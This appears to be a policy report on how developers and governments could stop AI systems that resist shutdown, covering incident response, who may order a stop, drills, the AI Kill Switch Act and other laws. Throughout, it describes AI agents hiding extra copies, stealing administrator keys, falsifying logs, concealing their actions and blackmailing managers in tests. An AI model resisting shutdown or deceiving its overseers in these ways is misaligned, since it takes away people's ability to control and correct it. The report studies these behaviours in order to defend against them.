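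The promise costs little to keep, and it might reassure a model that cares about being destroyed. It offers little to a model that wants to finish its current task, because it can't do so in storage. Anthropic gives no test results showing that the promise changes behaviour. The promise also makes no explicit exception for a dangerous model, whose weights the company might need to destroy.

All these measures work better alongside an independent stop than in place of one. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 10% of emergencies, and an independent stop fails in one in ten of those cases. Shutdown then fails in 1% of emergencies. Training that halves how often the model resists reduces this to 0.5%. If the developer then gives up the independent stop, and resistance always succeeds, shutdown fails in 5% of emergencies. The training may also have worked least on the models that cause emergencies,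 and a thief who has the weights can train the neutrality away.

### One incident under two plans

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 300 agents to maintain its own software, and hospitals use the same model to schedule operations. At 1 am on a Sunday, an agent that has to move a database by morning finds an administrator's key in an old file. It creates two accounts and starts 40 extra copies of itself on idle machines. It treats anything that interrupts the move as an obstacle, though it isn't trying to survive. The developer could have a shutdown plan that assumes a model may malfunction but won't work against the people stopping it, or one that allows for the model working against them.

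| Step | Plan for a passive model | Plan for a model that may resist |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An AI monitor reads logs in which the agent has labelled the copies as routine. Hospitals report delays at 7 am. | At 1:02 am, a simple program detects an unapproved administrator account. It suspends the account and alerts an engineer. |
| Decide | The engineer asks an agent what is wrong, and it blames a backlog. She orders a stop at 7:40. | The engineer checks the network equipment, sees unlisted copies and decides at 1:20 to stop every agent. |
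| Order | She posts the order in a chat that the agents can read. Ten copies move to other machines. | She phones the infrastructure team and the cloud company, which verify her identity. |
| Execute | The stop command ends the 300 listed agents but misses the copies, which use different accounts. | Both teams refuse to renew permissions and cut network access. By 1:40 the known machines are idle. |
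| Confirm | A dashboard that relies on the agents' own server shows none running. | Network equipment shows traffic from six machines missing from the list. Staff disconnect them at 2:10. |
| Keep off | Staff restart the database move at 9 am. The surviving copies give the new agents the stolen key. | Staff save the logs, lock away the weights, replace the keys and delete the new accounts before restarting anything. |

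The second plan has drawbacks even when it works. The hospitals spend Sunday on an older scheduling program that needs more staff, and the developer pays for equipment it rarely uses. The program that caught the new account had also raised two false alarms that month. If the agents had simply become stuck repeating a harmless task, the passive plan would have stopped them and cost less.

The second plan also depends on the early warning. If the agent had used the night to start an open-weight model on a rented server abroad, that copy would have kept running even after the developer shut down every machine it owned.

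## What must developers decide, commit to and rehearse?

A well-protected shutdown mechanism is useless if nobody with the authority to use it does. On 27 June 2026, three weeks before OpenAI stopped its agents, staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to a test and advised letting the test continue. A developer can decide in advance who may order a stop, on what evidence, and what happens if those people disagree or can't be reached.

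### Who may order a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues recommend making one person or team clearly responsible for the whole process. They suggest a security operations centre, a team that monitors a company's systems, typically around the clock. An analyst there would pass a serious alert to the centre's director, who could call an emergency meeting or take the matter to the company's head of information security.

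A developer can name one owner and still let other people stop the model. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pause it by pulling the Andon cord. Amazon similarly lets customer-service staff pull a product from distribution after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues don't say how an AI developer should divide this authority.

Suppose three executives share the authority. In a real emergency, the model has a 20% chance of persuading each of them that no stop is needed. Each is unreachable 10% of the time. In a harmless incident, each has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting a stop. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

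| Who must agree to a stop | Persuasion prevents a justified stop | Too few executives are reachable | A harmless incident leads to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of the three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 27.1% | 0.01% |

If any one of the three executives can order a stop, the model has to persuade all of them not to, instead of just one when the decision must be unanimous. Letting any one of them order a stop also causes more false alarms, which a company can tolerate when it pauses a few agents but not when it cuts off a hospital. The figures in the table are invented, and the first two rows would look worse if all three executives relied on the same misleading summary.

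Unlike a shutdown, a restart should need more than one person's approval, so that a model can't get itself switched back on by persuading one person. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar rule in COVID-19 vaccine trials. If a participant fell ill, either the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial, but it could resume only after the board had investigated and regulators had reviewed the board's recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. O'Brien and colleagues admit this process can be cumbersome, but a developer could adopt a lighter version in which the heads of security and safety must both approve a restart.

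### What evidence is enough

O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a threshold that a developer could set in advance for the threat that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. If the developer found evidence that someone had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by similar means, it would call an emergency meeting, limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older one.

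No comparable thresholds exist for loss of control. Somani and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs are best. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers set up clear escalation protocols and prepare containment measures that are rapid and flexible. Until there is such an agreement, each developer has to choose its own thresholds. It might use something like this:

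| Evidence | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| One automatic alert about an agent | Pause that agent | A monitoring program or any engineer on duty |
| An agent has altered a log or created an account without permission | Pause every agent that can reach the same systems | Any responder on duty |
| An agent has interfered with a stop or copied model weights without permission | Stop the model everywhere inside the company | Any one of three named executives, or the senior responder if none answers within 15 minutes |
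| Customers' agents show the same behaviour | Withdraw the model from customers as well | Two of the three executives, or one if the others are unreachable |

Some commercial tools already let operators choose how much to shut down. According to Axios, Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account.

No threshold in the table requires proof that the model intends harm, because establishing a motive would usually take too long. Thresholds will still miss some dangers, so O'Brien and colleagues also want people to be able to trigger a stop when no threshold has been met, and staff to be trained to handle behaviour nobody has foreseen. Thresholds can also be too sensitive, and staff who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them.

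### When leaders are unreachable or disagree

O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to set a chain of command for when top decision-makers are unavailable. The chain needs time limits for responding, because otherwise an engineer may spend the emergency calling the chief executive. When a limit passes, authority to stop the model should move to the next person in the chain, who should be on duty.

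The plan has to specify whether the model stays on while people disagree about shutting it down. In June 2026, Fable 5 stayed available for hours while Anthropic's executives disputed the government's demand to withdraw it, but that dispute was about misuse. If the model itself may be the danger, delay gives it more time to act, so the safer default is to pause it before debating the shutdown. The developer could require the people who approve restarts to review each pause within a day, so that one cautious executive can't keep a product off indefinitely.

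A company can also decide how far to bind its leaders. O'Brien and colleagues list several ways to make a plan binding, including automatic responses, voluntary commitments and penalties for non-compliance. A binding trigger protects leaders from pressure, because a model or a salesperson has less to gain from arguing with someone who has no discretion. But it also stops leaders from overriding a badly designed trigger. Like automatic triggers, binding rules therefore suit brief pauses better than broad withdrawals.

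### Protecting decision-makers from the model

In tests, models have blackmailed fictional managers and lied about their own actions. A few rules would make such tactics less effective against real decision-makers:

- They don't discuss the shutdown with the model under suspicion, or rely on another copy of it to summarise the evidence.
- They get at least some of their evidence from people and equipment the model can't influence.
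- Anyone who receives a threat or a personal appeal from the model reports it and passes the decision to a deputy, without penalty.
- The model has no access to the list of deputies or to their messages.

The rule about deputies makes blackmail less useful, because an agent that has found one manager's secret can't use it to pressure the next person. The rule works only if managers trust the company to handle the secret discreetly.

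Responders may also want to conceal that they have noticed a problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes let intruders continue to learn who they are and what they want. Secrecy would also give an agent less reason to start arguing or hiding. But the agent would stay active and could collect passwords, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. A company that allows secret observation should limit it to minutes, or first cut the agent off from anything valuable.

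Staff may need protection from their employer too. An engineer who expects to be punished if a shutdown proves unnecessary will hesitate to order one, even if the plan gives them the authority. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments establish disclosure channels and whistleblower safeguards for developers' employees.

### The commercial pressure to keep running

Customers whose applications break in a shutdown may switch to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers use their contracts to reserve the right to restrict or withdraw a model, and to require customers in safety-critical work to have a backup. Customers then know the risk before they build on the model, and the developer has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

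Even the most important customers need to prepare for a complete loss of access. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping its model available to approved customers during an emergency, but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue from there.

Competition also affects what companies are willing to promise. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* sets out the company's reasons. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

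The argument about falling behind is much weaker for emergency shutdowns than for development. A company could lose its lead after months of delay, but probably not after a day's pause. The argument about incentives applies to both. Staff who know that declaring an emergency will cost millions may look for reasons why the threshold hasn't been met. A developer can reduce this temptation by making the first response cheap and having someone who isn't responsible for revenue judge the evidence.

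Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's policy would let it consider releasing a model with "critical risk", its highest category, if a rival had already released a similar one. Even if this exception is justified for releases, it would make no sense in a shutdown plan, because a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make it any safer to leave one's own running.

Companies do sometimes accept the losses that come with stopping. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had paused two weeks of training on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. This shows some willingness to stop, but OpenAI paused development, not a product that customers were paying for, and it did so after a public embarrassment. In late July, experts had told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the break-in might already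 have crossed the level at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause.

### Why internal models need the same plan

The July incident came mainly from an internal model. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests where the incident happened.

Policies can have the same gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, covers publicly released models but covers internal ones only "in some cases".

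An internal model may be more dangerous than a public one. It can be more capable than any public model, and it may run with fewer safeguards because researchers want to measure what it can do. It also has easier access to the company's source code, login systems and stored weights, which it could use to resist a shutdown. A shutdown plan that takes effect only at release therefore starts too late.

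Internal models are easier to stop in one respect, because no customer loses a service. Suppose a needless pause costs $1 million in lost research time and a justified one prevents $99 million of harm. By the formula for false alarms, the company should pause once it thinks the danger is more than 1% likely. The main obstacle is that the people best placed to notice a problem are often the researchers whose work the pause would delay.

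### OpenAI's rules since the incident

OpenAI requires staff to pause flagged activity after the most severe alerts unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Its monitoring system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to Fortune (2026). A pause could therefore come up to an hour after the first detection.

The rule for staff makes stopping the default. If it had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, responders would have had to pause the agents by 12:33 unless they had shown that the alert was false. That deadline was more than four hours before an agent created an administrator account.

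However, the rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff understood what had caused the alert but thought it acceptable. Responders could make the same mistake again if they are allowed to dismiss an alert as false because the behaviour seems normal for the test. A stricter rule would treat an alert as false only if the activity hadn't happened or someone had authorised it.

OpenAI has made several other changes:

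- It is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.
- It requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It is training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.
- It is building a system of graded responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as the end goal.

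The monitoring is partly automated. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes programs that flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use.

OpenAI is also rewriting its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates to 2023. Under the 2025 version, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That process may suit a release decision, which can take weeks, but it doesn't specify whom an engineer should call in an emergency at night. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to a separate incident response plan but doesn't name anyone who may order a shutdown.

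### What developers' policies cover

Most published safety policies cover what a company will do before it finishes or releases a dangerous model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting plans to release a model, and eight included conditions for halting development. The table shows METR's findings for five of the leading developers.

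| Developer | Listed risk closest to shutdown resistance | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autonomous AI research and development | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | None; its policy covers cyber, chemical and biological risks | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Loss of control | Yes | No |

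METR identified nine elements across these policies. None is a procedure for stopping a model that is already running, although an individual policy could include one. Without such a procedure, a company could keep its promise not to release a model and still be unable to stop the thousands of copies its own engineers use.

Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. But its thresholds describe how a model could help someone carry out an attack, so a model wouldn't reach one just by resisting shutdown. xAI's policy covers loss of control, but METR notes that the company relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Such benchmarks are a weak guide to shutdown resistance as long as models can recognise tests.

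Google DeepMind addresses resistance most directly. In September 2025, it extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations" (Google DeepMind, 2025). But that version calls its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and doesn't tie them to explicit criteria for accepting a risk, so a model could reach one of these levels without triggering any particular decision. An April 2026 update added a section on governance, which the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company's separate plan for controlling agents assumes that a powerful agent may try to evade oversight, and that businesses may at some point need to be able to shut one down in real time.

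OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also counts the inability to shut a model down as a loss of control. It sorts models into three tiers by their autonomy and ability to deceive, but describes most of these tiers as exploratory too.

Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically, according to Axios. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. This priority is defensible, since an automatic shutdown won't trigger if the monitor misses the problem. But OpenAI's experience in June shows that detection isn't enough when staff have no rule for what to do next.

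### What a realistic drill would test

Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises to check that escalation protocols work. In the easiest kind to run, staff talk through an imaginary emergency. This can reveal that two executives each think the other has the final say. Some drills also have to stop a real system, because a discussion won't reveal that an emergency key has expired or that the cloud company's phone number is out of date.

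Because a model might cooperate only when it recognises a drill, organisers can have a security specialist play the agent, with the same permissions the agent has. A demanding drill might include the following:

- It starts at night, without warning, when two of the three executives with authority are unreachable.
- The specialist forges log entries and sends staff plausible reasons to wait.
- Someone impersonates an executive and cancels the stop order.
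- The organisers hide a running copy of a harmless model on a machine missing from the company's list, and staff fail if they declare the shutdown complete before finding it.
- After the stop, a senior manager presses for an early restart because a large customer is losing money.

The organisers would time each step, from the first alert until independent evidence confirms that the model has stopped. They could also cut off access for a few customers who have agreed to it, to test whether those customers' backups work.

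A mistake during a drill could cause a real outage, and staff might dismiss a real emergency as a drill. Staff should therefore treat every order as real until a designated person outside the response team ends the drill. A specialist playing the model also can't reproduce everything it might do, such as coordinating hundreds of copies at once.

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. At 95% confidence, passing twelve monthly drills in a row rules out only failure rates above about 22%. A failed drill is more useful, provided the company fixes the fault and repeats the drill.

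### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read a company's policies and see when they change. OpenAI, for example, promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days. But outsiders can't tell from a published policy whether anyone would answer the phone in an emergency, and a company has good reason to keep the technical details of its shutdown procedure private. Someone independent therefore has to inspect the company's shutdown preparations from the inside.

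Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls he lists include monitoring models and ensuring they don't break into other systems. He doesn't mention any requirement that the companies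 be able to shut a model down.

The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too demanding.

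An auditor could still learn a lot from simple checks. It could call the emergency number at an hour of its choosing, pick a running copy of a model at random and ask staff to stop it, and read the records of past drills, including failures. It could then publish how long each step took without revealing where the company keeps its keys. But the companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first audits may begin before there are standards to check against.

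## What can governments require, and can they stop a system themselves?

The White House accord is voluntary, and no US federal law requires developers to be able to turn off their models. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, gives the lack of such a requirement as the reason for the bill. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

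### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. In the draft that Lieu's office published, dated 13 July, the act applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates one.
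- It offers the system to others through an online service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition is ambiguous. A model released in January earned nothing the year before, so if "such technology" means that particular model, the act would not cover the newest systems for up to a year. If it means the company's large models in general, the act would apply immediately. The department could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

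The department's powers depend on a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

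The table sets the bill's provisions against the six steps of a shutdown.

| Step | What the bill provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company reports a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it | Whether the company has to monitor its models |
| Decide | The department consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and may order proportionate action once an incident has occurred | When the company should act without an order |
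| Order | The company tells operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order may affect them | How the company checks that an order is genuine |
| Execute | The company must be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down | How fast, and against what opposition |
| Confirm | The company confirms that it has complied, and the department verifies this by audit, telemetry or inspection | How soon the department must check |
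| Keep off | The company preserves the model's weights and telemetry | Who may approve a restart, and when an order ends |

The confirm step is the best part of the design because the department doesn't have to take the company's word. Under the bill, the department must also consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill uses the term "deployment-corrections framework" for these measures, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their 2023 catalogue.

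A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in effect meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that earns $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than complying. The department could then ask the Attorney General to sue, which would take time.

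### No standard for resistance

Interference with a shutdown comes first on the bill's list of incidents, so its drafters clearly had resistance in mind. But the bill only requires "a technical capability" to shut a system down, and does not expressly require that capability to work against a system that interferes with it. A single administrator command would seem to satisfy the bill, even if an agent could steal the administrator's password.

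The emergency power therefore depends partly on the company's own shutdown mechanism. If a model sabotages its shutdown, the department can order the company to shut it down, but the company may have only the mechanism that has just failed. The daily fine gives the company a strong reason to improvise, but much of what it would need takes months to build.

The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Thirty days is fair for a late form but far too long for a stop mechanism that fails during an emergency.

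When it writes the detailed rules, the department could fill these gaps by requiring a separate path for the stop, evidence the model can't alter, and regular drills. The bill doesn't oblige it to do so, and the shutdown standards it must publish within 180 days would be voluntary.

### Whether the bill would have covered July 2026

The sponsors say their bill addresses both OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the government's removal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its text fits neither case well.

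OpenAI's agents concealed their actions and pursued a goal nobody had given them, which would ordinarily count as a covered incident. But the bill covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test of hacking skill. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that the exclusion leaves out the scenarios that prompted the bill. The department could reply that the test ended when the agents left their closed environment, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which supports this reading, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a court could rule either way.

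Some exclusion is necessary because researchers provoke models into resisting shutdown thousands of times to study the behavior, and a company that had to report every case might stop running these tests. The bill could instead exclude only events whose effects stay inside the test.

A smaller problem is that the bill covers only firms that serve third parties, so a company that kept all its models to itself would be exempt, however capable they were. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, but OpenAI would probably still be covered because of its public products. The bill requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an internal model that cost enough to develop.

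The reporting deadline would not have helped much either. If the 15 days had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff first traced suspicious activity to the test, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day most of the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Anthropic's case falls outside the bill for another reason. Officials acted because of what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could help people do, but an order under the bill requires an incident that has already occurred, and a dangerous ability alone does not qualify. Even under the bill, the government would probably have had to use export law again, which the sponsors call awkward.

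### Senator Kennedy's bill

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

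On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. According to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul said the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor.

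The House bill's thresholds would partly address Paul's worry about scope, because they would exempt nearly all medical software. A health company that earned $500 million from a product built on a frontier model could still meet the thresholds.

One objection doesn't show how a vote would have gone, but there were other discouraging signs. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI. The day before his attempt, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators thought none of the AI bills was moving. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone.

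Neither bill has become law. H.R. 9917 doesn't appear to have advanced since the U.S. House received it in July, and both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Moran has a companion proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

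### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which he signed a year later, instead requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

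The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk. Among the forms of shutdown, this is market removal, so it wouldn't necessarily cover copies running inside the developer.

| | H.R. 9917 | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not law | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
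| Must developers be able to shut a model down? | Yes | No | No | No express duty for general-purpose models |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Can the government order a model's withdrawal? | Yes, after an incident | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

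The AI Act mentions a stop button, but for a different class of system. People overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for most of these systems to as late as December 2027.

California's law handles testing better than the House bill does. Its definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion wouldn't obviously cover an agent that falsified its records during the test. The law also requires developers to address the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It can bring shutdown resistance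 to the state's attention, but it gives officials no power to stop the model.

### Britain's refusal

In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea within days. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop anyone developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks switching off access would do little to protect a country from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

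This is a good argument against relying on a national switch but a weaker one against having it, because if a rogue agent were running in a British data centre, the British government might be the only one with legal authority to stop it. In its reply, the government addresses only a ban on access, which is different from a power to halt machines.

The government has also turned down a broader measure, a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. More than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but the government said it wasn't the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

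Burnham's tone had changed by 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement, and the first is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion. Burnham also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that covers data centres. His office describes the bill as a way to toughen defences and speed up the reporting of attacks, and his announcement doesn't mention a power to switch anything off.

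### If the company can't or won't act

All these laws and proposals depend on a company carrying out the shutdown. In an October 2026 Brown University paper, Colgan and colleagues considered what US authorities could do if the company didn't. They ranked the possible responses from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the business running the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
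| 2 | Disconnect the network and revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
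| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Several of the six rungs can fail together if the system is capable enough, just as a developer's own safeguards can. For instance, false monitoring data defeats the first rung and delays all the others, because nobody sees a reason to act.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical security company that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments. The security company's monitoring misses this because the agent falsifies the logs. The model's original developer can't intervene because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

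H.R. 9917 would probably not help here. A mid-sized security company is unlikely to earn $500 million from the system, and the developer, which earns enough, couldn't carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues complain more generally that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

They conclude that if the US government decided tomorrow to cut the power to a rogue system, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. The realistic way to compel an unwilling company is through the courts. Even with legal authority, officials would have to find the right building, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost grid power.

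The paper focuses on moderately dangerous systems in known locations, where preparation could make the most difference. It excludes civilisational emergencies, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles.

### Chips that need permission to run

A government could avoid some of this search if chips stopped working without permission. The Center for a New American Security's proposal for licensed chips, mentioned earlier as a backup for developers, could also serve as a public safeguard. In a typical design, the chip checks a digitally signed licence that allows it a set amount of computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. To stop a system, the authority only has to withhold the next licence, and the chip rejects licences with forged signatures.

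If a chip's licence needs signatures from both the manufacturer and a government, either can stop the chip by refusing to sign, which makes a shutdown easier to order but also easier to abuse. If one signature is enough, the chip stops only if both refuse.

Licensing would take years to cover most chips, because the ones already in use don't have the mechanism. If every new chip had it from today, the world's AI computing capacity doubled each year and nobody retired an old chip, chips without it would still provide an eighth of capacity after three years. That might be too little for a frontier model to spread widely, but the open-weight model that copied itself across three continents needed only one chip for each copy.

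Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which, as introduced in 2025, mainly required exported chips to verify their location. CyberScoop describes the bill as a kill switch for semiconductors and reports growing support for including it in the annual defence bill. Location checks could help officials find a rogue system, but they would still need a way to stop it.

### Objections to a mandated switch

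CyberScoop's main objection to a required kill switch is that it is a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. The article compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The article concedes that the comparison is limited, since the Clipper Chip exposed private messages, while the risk with a kill switch is that attackers could take a service offline.

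The objection is weaker against H.R. 9917 than the comparison suggests. Under the bill, the company receives an order and carries it out, so the government has no switch of its own. Companies can already turn off their own services, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours, so an attacker who can reach those controls could do the same without the bill. The danger would grow if the department's rules required every developer to install the same remote mechanism. It is greatest for licensed chips, because someone who stole the signing key could keep a rogue system running, and blocking the delivery of licences could stop computer systems at hospitals and banks.

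A government might also abuse the power. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a shop's AI agent issuing unintended refunds, and it limits the response only by requiring that it be proportionate. An order takes effect before any court reviews it and has no end date. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. CyberScoop adds that foreign governments may avoid American AI if Washington can have it turned off, which would strengthen Europe's desire for its own technology.

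Supporters of the bill can point out that the government already acts without such a law. In June 2026 it used export controls to take two models off the market, with no procedure designed for the purpose. The bill would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred and a report to Congress, and it would allow a challenge in court. But officials could still use export law when the new procedure was inconvenient. An order that expired after two weeks unless a judge extended it would be a better protection than the bill's appeal, which counts as refused if the department doesn't respond.

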